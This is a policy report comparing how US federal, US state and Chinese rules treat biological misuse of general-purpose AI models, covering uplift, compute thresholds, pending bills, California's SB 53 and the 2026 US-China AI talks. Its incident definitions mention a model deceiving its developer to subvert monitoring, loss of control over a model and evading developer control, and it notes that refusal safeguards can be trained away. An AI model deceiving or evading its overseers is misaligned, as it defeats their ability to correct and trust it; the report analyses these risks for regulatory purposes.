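# How US and Chinese rules treat biological misuse of general-purpose AI models

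## What biological misuse of AI means, and what makes a rule binding in each country

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. Biological misuse means using such a model to help design, make, obtain or release a harmful biological agent. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading general-purpose models, and officials in both countries have produced texts relevant to this risk, including statutes, technical standards, agreements with individual companies and statements of principle. Some of these texts carry fines, some determine whether a company may launch a product, and many are not binding.

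Both countries outlaw biological weapons and are parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing and stockpiling them. US federal law allows a life sentence for anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, and China's Criminal Law punishes people who illegally make, trade or spread dangerous pathogens. But these laws are aimed at the person with the pathogen and do little about a company whose model answered that person's questions, because the company will rarely have known what the person intended. Rules on AI models are meant to cover the company, and to apply before anyone has committed a crime.

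### How a model could help, and why regulators look at uplift

An AI model can most obviously help by finding and combining knowledge. The relevant biology is scattered across textbooks, papers and laboratory manuals, and an untrained person does not know which parts apply to their case or which are out of date. A model can gather this material and explain it at that person's level. It can also break a long project into steps and work out what each step needs.

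Troubleshooting is less obvious and probably matters more. Laboratory work fails often, and for reasons that published methods leave out. Experienced scientists recognise the causes because they have failed in the same way before, usually next to a colleague who could tell them what went wrong. Skill that people learn by practice and seldom write down is called tacit knowledge. An AI assistant that can suggest what to change after a failed attempt is described to it might replace some of this knowledge.

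Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other resources available to them, such as a search engine. In the simplest study design, researchers give two similar groups the same task, one with the internet alone and the other with the internet plus the model, and compare the results. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 out of 100 succeed with the model. The uplift is five percentage points, which is a 50% increase in the success rate. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, even an uplift of five percentage points could matter if enough people tried.

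Regulators are worried about whether more people become able to do harm, and checking whether a fact is already public doesn't measure that. Most of biology is public, and medicine depends on its staying so. If a rule stopped models from repeating any public fact with a conceivable harmful use, it would block much of an undergraduate microbiology course. But a rule that exempted everything public would allow a model to pick the few relevant facts out of a vast literature, put them in order and correct the user's mistakes.

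Uplift is still awkward to regulate, because it depends on the person using the model and on the baseline for comparison. An explanation that greatly improves a novice's chances may add nothing to what a specialist already knows. The baseline also changes over time. Once a capable model is available with open weights, meaning that its developer has published the parameters for anyone to download, run and alter, another model of equal ability adds almost no uplift over what people already have. A developer could then report, in good faith, a negligible increase with each release while the total kept rising. Whoever chooses the baseline therefore has considerable influence over the measured uplift.

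A more basic objection is that information was never the main obstacle, because someone still has to obtain materials and equipment and do difficult work by hand. This seems a fair criticism of tests that only score a model's written answers. It applies less to troubleshooting, where the model helps with the manual work. Legal texts cannot settle how much uplift current models give, which is a question for experiments.

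### The ladder of legal force

Each country can set rules for AI models through several kinds of instrument, and an instrument's name does not reliably indicate its effect. For example, an American "order" may not bind any company, and a product's launch in China may depend on whether it meets a "recommended" standard.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
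| **United States** | | | |
| Federal statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Anyone within its terms | Whatever Congress provides, such as fines or prison |
| Agency rule | A federal agency, using a power that Congress gave it | Anyone within the terms of the rule | The penalties in the underlying statute |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; companies only where a statute lets the president reach them | Nothing for a company, unless a statute supplies a penalty |
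| Agreement with a company | An agency and the company together | Those who sign | Whatever the terms provide, which may be only the end of the agreement |
| State law | A state legislature, normally with the governor's signature | Companies within the state's reach | Penalties under the state's own law |
| **China** | | | |
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Anyone within its terms | Fines, closure or, for crimes, prison |
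| Departmental measures | Ministries and bodies of similar rank | Anyone within their terms, inside the limits of higher law | Warnings and limited fines, plus heavier penalties that existing laws provide |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Suppliers of the product or service | A ban on supplying it, and penalties under other laws |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards authorities | Nobody, taken alone | Nothing, taken alone |
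| Technical document | A standards committee | Nobody, taken alone | Nothing, taken alone |
| Framework | A standards committee or other official body | Nobody | Nothing |

In the United States, how hard a rule is to undo matters nearly as much as whether it is binding. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one. To repeal a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will hold up in court. Only Congress can repeal a federal statute. Agency rules have also become easier to challenge since 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that tries to regulate AI models under an old law that doesn't mention AI is now more likely to lose in court.

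State law is hard to place in this ranking. Federal law overrides it where the two conflict, and Congress can also choose to displace it. Until Congress does so, a state statute that carries a fine binds a company more firmly than an executive order that directs agencies to write guidance. Agreements are weaker still. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, works with developers through such agreements.

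China's hierarchy of rules has one more level near the top, the administrative regulations of the State Council, which rank between laws and departmental measures. Most of the detailed rules on AI services are in departmental measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, where no higher law covers the matter, departmental measures may create only warnings, public criticism and fines up to a ceiling set by the State Council. Chinese measures therefore often refer to other laws for serious penalties.

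Standards cause the most confusion about what is binding in China. The Standardization Law requires suppliers to meet GB standards but only encourages them to adopt GB/T standards (the T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended"). National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts the standards on AI security. It also issues technical documents, which it can produce faster than national standards, and the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has the least authority of these documents.

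A recommended standard can still become binding in practice if regulators rely on it. Many public generative AI services in China must complete a filing before launch, which involves registering and submitting a security assessment. If officials judge the assessment against a recommended standard, a company that ignores the standard does not get its filing. The company has little recourse, since Chinese courts do not accept suits against departmental measures themselves, and it has a strong reason to comply if it expects to bring its next model to the same regulator.

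### Four labels and a three-question test

This report uses four labels to describe how binding a rule is. An obligation is **mandatory** if the law requires it and those who do not comply face a penalty or are refused a permission. It is **required in practice** if it is officially optional but an authority applies it when deciding whether to grant a permission. It is **voluntary** if it comes from an agreement, standard or policy that a company can choose whether to follow. A text is **aspirational** if it states an official aim but does not give any identifiable party a duty.

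To find the right label for any text, ask three things:

1. Who is bound?
2. To do what?
3. What follows a breach?

The labels apply to individual obligations rather than to whole documents. A statute may impose heavy fines in one article and declare state support for safety research in the next, and that declaration is aspirational even though it is in a statute. The label also depends on who has the obligation. An executive order that requires an agency to study biological risk is binding on the agency but places no new obligation on AI companies.

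California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in 2025, is an example of a mandatory rule. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which the act defines by the computing power used in training and by annual revenue above $500 million. Among other things, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers must have thresholds in their frameworks, but the act lets them decide how much uplift is too much.

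The Chinese example is GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services. On its own the standard is voluntary, and breaching it has no consequences, but the filing makes it required in practice for any company that wants to launch a public service. The company has to check its training data and its model's answers against the standard's list of risks, and it cannot lawfully open the service to the public if the results do not satisfy the regulator. The standard is still not law, since the CAC could change how it uses the standard without anyone amending a statute.

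### What the two governments told each other in 2026

The comparison has become more pressing because the leaders of the two countries took up AI safety again in 2026. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping discussed AI risks in California in November 2023, their officials met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, and in Lima that November the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Now that talks have resumed under President Donald Trump, each government has a practical interest in what the other can make its companies do. However, the official record of the 2026 talks contains almost nothing about biology.

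Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May. The White House fact sheet that followed, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, rare earths, farm goods, Iran and North Korea, but doesn't mention AI or biological weapons. The only pathogen in it is avian influenza, in a line about poultry imports. Around the time of the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models out of the hands of nonstate actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. This remark by one official is probably the nearest that either government came to discussing biological misuse, since uplift matters most for small groups and individuals.

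Just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries held a dialogue on AI within their trade consultations for the first time, according to a report by China's state radio (总台环球资讯广播), *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). The official Chinese account of the White House talks on September 24, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), reports that Xi proposed continuing the dialogue, jointly preventing the misuse and malicious use of AI, and keeping the technology under human control. Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. "Misuse" could cover biology, but neither leader explicitly mentioned it in that account.

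The formal results were limited. The seventh point in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the Chinese list of eight agreed points, covers AI. It provides for a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two things using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither the Chinese list nor the parts of the American fact sheet quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions biology. Berkowitz also pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. It is therefore unclear whether one government would have to tell the other that a model had helped somebody work on a pathogen.

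The most concrete idea came on November 10, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the remarks and noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails. Such an exchange could include tests for biological uplift, but Bessent did not say it would.

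Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the American accounts of what they agreed go further than the Chinese one. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). A day later he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together (Sputnik, 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致*, 2026). Bessent described an agreement that humans would always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese readout (Yang and Wang, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout doesn't mention joint rules or biology. Because the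 accounts differ, it seems safer to rely on the dialogue and channel that both sides put in writing in September.

Judged by the three questions, these statements bind at most the two governments, which agreed to talk and keep a line of communication open, with no consequence if they stop. For an AI company, the statements are aspirational. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. For now, any duty a developer in either country has over biological misuse comes from that country's own rules.

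## The US federal reporting requirement of 2023, its repeal and the bills to replace it

For about a year, the US government required developers of the largest AI models to report the results of their own tests of whether the models could help with biological weapons. The requirement was in section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no binding federal requirement seems to have replaced it. Two bills and a discussion draft in Congress would create one, and all three go well beyond reporting.

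### How a wartime supply law reached AI companies

Biden's order reached private companies through the Defense Production Act. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) describes this as a Korean War-era law that lets the president speed up and expand the supply of goods for national defence. Its best-known use is to make factories fill military orders before civilian ones, but it also lets the government collect information from industry. The Commerce Department had used that power for decades to survey sectors such as shipbuilding and semiconductors. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

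Those penalties made the reporting duty mandatory. But the fine is very small compared with the cost of training a large model, so the threat of prison was probably the only penalty that could worry an executive.

Whether the act stretched this far is open to argument, and the courts never settled it. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, singled out Biden's reliance on a Cold War defence law for testing and reporting requirements on AI. The objection is that Congress wrote the act to keep the military supplied, and a chatbot sold to the public is not a military supply. In the order's defence, the government buys AI for military use and has to know whether it is safe and reliable, and asking companies for information is the mildest thing the act allows. This seems a decent answer for a reporting duty but would be a much weaker one for a ban or a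 licence, which is one reason anyone who wants those has to go to Congress.

### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition's first example is a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which comes close to a legal definition of uplift for novices. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the definition with comments (CNAS 2023).

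The order counted a model as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Scharre of CNAS explained that this was because users can easily train those refusals away.

Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, with the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
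- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of it, and what the company had done about the results.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, the order required the reports to include the results of any tests on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This was the first item on the order's list, ahead of software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

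Section 4.2 required a company to report the results of any biological tests it had run, but did not require it to run them. A developer that had never tested for biological uplift had nothing to disclose, and one that had found substantial uplift could still release the model after telling the government. The requirement let officials learn what companies knew, but left every decision about the model to the company.

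### The two compute thresholds

Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the order used the amount of computation in training to determine which models were covered. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* gives the thresholds as more than 10^26 operations for any model, or more than 10^23 for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data (strings of DNA, RNA or protein). The law firm noted that these conditions did not expressly require the model to be a dual-use foundation model. In practice, the amount of computation therefore probably determined which companies had to report.

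The usual estimate of training computation is:

computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust its parameters, for a total of about six.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10^26 and has to be reported. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights the company published in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. It was among the most capable open-weight models of its year, but its training compute was well below the threshold.

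For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters used. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. By the formula, training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold.

The biological threshold was lower because specialised biology models are small. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took roughly 10^24 operations to train, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. General-purpose models, including chatbots, were subject only to the general threshold of 10^26. Even one trained on every published virology paper would not have fallen under the lower threshold, because papers are text rather than biological sequences and make up a small share of its training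 data.

### What computation says about biological risk

Training computation is a poor measure of a model's biological capability. If two companies train models of the same size, but only one removes papers on dangerous pathogens from its training data, training takes nearly the same number of operations for both models, but they may differ a lot in what a would-be attacker could learn from them.

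Developers can also add capability after the main training run. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one and pass on much of its skill at a fraction of the cost. Scharre put the cost of modifying a finished model at a few hundred dollars, and the computation involved adds almost nothing to the training total. A model can also do better on a hard question by spending more computation on the answer, or by searching the literature and running biological software. A threshold based on training computation does not account for any of this.

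The worst problem is probably that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed halved every year (an assumption for illustration), a skill that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. The reporting requirement would have covered the first model to have the skill and missed the later ones, including any with open weights.

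Even so, there are good reasons to use a computing threshold as a first filter. A company knows its computing budget before training starts, but it cannot test biological skill until it has a model. The calculation is quick, and officials can compare it with chip purchases and electricity use. Universities and small firms do not have to report. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer only has to do some paperwork, because the report itself includes the biological test results.

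By outside estimates, no model on the market had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a few weeks after the repeal, was probably the first. Companies also had to report planned training, so the government could still receive reports on models that did not exist yet. California and New York later used the same threshold in their laws.

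### The proposed rule and the repeal

The Commerce Department first surveyed developers in early 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and industrial surveys, tried to make the reports routine with *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would report too. The bureau would then send follow-up questions, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The answers would cover development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-team tests for dangerous capabilities, according to WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to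 monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024). The bureau's examples of such capabilities included helping non-experts develop biological weapons. Akin's summary of who would have to report mentions no separate threshold for biological sequence models, so the proposal looks narrower than the order on that point.

The proposal never bound anyone, because a proposed rule has no force until the agency issues a final version. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* named Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act as its two principal bases, and Trump's repeal of the order removed the first. Three days after the repeal, Trump told agencies to review whatever they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

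The Defense Production Act remained in force after the repeal. A later president could try to use it to require reporting again, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act's information-gathering power, which it grants for limited periods. But that president's successor could cancel the requirement just as quickly.

### Whether any federal duty exists now

As of early December 2026, no federal law or rule seems to require an AI developer to report what its model can do in biology. Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up government testing of advanced models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it voluntary "in name only".

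The White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline. An auditor might well look at biological risk, but hiring one is not the same as reporting a dangerous capability to the government.

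A bill in Congress supports the conclusion that no binding reporting requirement exists, since there would be less need for it if Commerce could already demand such reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House in June. It would require certain developers to report dangerous incidents to Commerce, within seven days of discovering them according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

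### The bills before Congress

Three proposals under consideration are more ambitious. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
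| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | July version in committee; summary of the revision out in November | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
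| Main control | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, and power to block release |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the most detail on biology. Trahan wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, which may change some of the details below.

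According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill starts from the familiar 10^26 operations and adds duties as companies get bigger:

- Every developer above the line would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it deployed the model, and would tell Commerce about critical safety incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also write and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks from their models, including models in internal use.
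- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would have to let a licensed private verifier assess them continuously.

Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill covers biological misuse through its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. One way a model can contribute is by providing "assistance not otherwise publicly available" in developing or releasing a biological weapon. A large developer whose tests showed that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a pathogen would probably have to tell Commerce. This duty is the bill's closest equivalent to the old section 4.2, and it is stronger because the company would also need a framework that set thresholds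 for such risks.

The wording has a weakness, however, because the duty depends on what is publicly available, which changes over time. Once someone releases an open-weight model that can help a novice troubleshoot failed experiments, the next developer can argue that such help is now publicly available.

Incident reports would not fill the gap. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July text, gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours and lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require no harm: theft of or unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer. If a user gets help with a weapon from a model that is working normally, the 72 hours seem to start only after people have been hurt.

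Two other provisions look too lenient for biology. The private verifiers would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass while still posing considerable risk. The summary describes a power for Commerce to raise the compute threshold but none to lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous skills will appear in smaller models, and the regulator might need to lower the threshold.

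The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model's development or use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last 45 days provisionally and then 90 days at a time, and fines could reach $10 million per violation per day.

Supporters of the July bill, in statements collected by Capitol Releases, liked its focus on a handful of companies and argued that independent verifiers can adapt in a way that fixed rules cannot. That is an advantage in biology, where the tests change quickly. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that the government must set binding safety standards itself, because companies cannot be trusted to write their own rules. The groups have the better argument on biological misuse. The people who would suffer from a pathogen release are not the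 company's customers, so the company has little commercial reason to choose a strict limit.

#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Schiff's bill would require approval before a model's release. Prior approval is attractive for biology because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, or a pathogen after release. But it would control biological risk only if the regulator demanded good evidence about uplift and knew how much uplift was too much, and there is no agreed threshold. Critics also worry that licensing favours large companies, which can more easily wait for approval and pay lawyers.

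The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Hashim and colleagues consider this draft the strongest of the three. Government testing suits biology better than most subjects because government scientists can work with classified knowledge of biological weapons that private verifiers mostly lack. It would depend on the government hiring enough of these scientists, at salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

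The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule probably does less about biological misuse than it first appears to. It fits an AI agent that hacks a hospital better than a chatbot that answers questions for someone who later releases a pathogen, because in the second case a human takes the harmful action. Another problem is that although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

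#### State laws and the odds of passage

The sharpest dispute over the July FRONTIER Act was about a provision that would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers about transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary listed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the kind it targeted. TechNet, which represents technology executives, said that the country needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. Complying with a single set of rules costs less than complying with several, and the effects of a biological attack would not be confined to one state. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected to overriding state laws. Because some states already have binding rules that name biological weapons, a weak federal law that displaced them could have left companies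 with fewer duties than before. All three current proposals avoid that outcome.

Passing any of them will be hard. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus among lawmakers and a president still opposed to regulation. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help, but Trump can veto what they pass. A more immediate obstacle is that bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

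## State laws in California and New York

No federal reporting duty is in force, so the binding US rules on biological misuse of AI models come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed a similar law in July. None of the three laws limits a model's biological capabilities.

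SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a tougher bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight members of Congress from California had written to him that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 kept the transparency rules but dropped the audit and shutdown requirements.

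### Who counts as a frontier developer

The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. California also counts computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run. This brings in some models that would otherwise fall below the threshold, since developers now devote a growing share of their computation to those stages.

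A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the threshold by putting its models in a small subsidiary. But investment does not count as revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sold very little does not qualify as large, however capable its models are.

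The act does not set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### Where biological weapons enter the definition

Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

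- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act does not define "expert-level". A model that brings a complete beginner up to the standard of a good student could provide considerable uplift without giving expert-level help, and its developer could argue that it falls outside the definition.

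The definition excludes the risk from information that the public can already find in much the same form, as long as the source is not a foundation model. That condition closes the loophole in the July FRONTIER Act, because a developer cannot use a rival's open-weight model as proof that some kind of help is already public. The exclusion also applies only to information. Advice on why a particular experiment failed probably has no substantially similar public source, even if a textbook contains every fact behind it.

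### What developers must do

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

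Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The system cards that companies already publish with new models are enough if they contain this information.

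Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

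Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

**Whistleblowers.** The act bars retaliation against employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections apply only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises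 the late amendments that narrowed eligibility to this group. A staff virologist who runs the biological tests would be covered, but an engineer who saw the results probably would not. An outside contractor hired to test the model may not count as an employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

### Penalties, and what the act leaves to the company

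A large developer that breaks these publication, reporting or honesty rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the law sets no fine for them if they violate these duties. California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices, might fill this gap.

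The bigger limitation is that the act regulates how a company manages risk, not how much risk it may take. The company sets its own thresholds, and no provision specifies a biological test, requires a comparison with a control group or sets a maximum uplift. A company could rely on a written quiz and set its threshold very high. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

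Supporters have a reasonable defence of this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is true of biological testing, where a test written into a statute could be obsolete within a year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Verification looks weak at present, since the act requires no audit and gives no official the right to test a model.

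### A model that gives expert biological help

Suppose a large developer is a month from launching a model when its testers find that the model can guide a novice through work that normally needs an experienced virologist. The company's safeguards block most, but not all, such requests.

The developer does not have to publish anything about the finding before launch, but it must follow its framework. Launching without the safeguards the framework promises at this level of capability would be a violation.

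The state might not hear about the finding either. The confidential summaries cover risk from internal use, but the danger here comes mainly from future customers. A cautious company might include the finding anyway, because an employee could also misuse the model, but another could argue that it belongs elsewhere. The company also has no incident to report, because the act's list of incidents does not include discovering a capability in a test.

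The developer may then release the model if its own framework permits this. At launch it must publish a summary of the assessment and the results. It can redact details to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Some redaction makes sense in biology, since a full account of the tests would show an attacker which tasks the model is good at.

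The act doesn't stop a company from changing a framework that forbids a release, even by raising a threshold the day before launch. The company has 30 days to publish the change, so the public might see the new threshold only after the model is out. A court might hold that the old version bound the company until it published the new one, but the act's text is unclear on this.

Publishing a model's weights also requires a transparency report but no permission, because "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million would have fewer duties. It could leave the biological finding out of its transparency report, as long as nothing it published about the risk was misleading.

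### Whether a blocked attempt is a reportable incident

Now suppose the model is on the market, and a user spends a week trying to get help with a pathogen. The safeguards refuse every request and the company closes the account. To be reportable, this would have to fit one of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Does the blocked attempt fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. The user never touched the weights, and nobody was hurt |
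| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No. There was no harm |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No. The model worked as intended |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No. Any deception came from the user |

So the company has no duty to report the attempt. The 24-hour rule does not create one, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. The company may still call the police.

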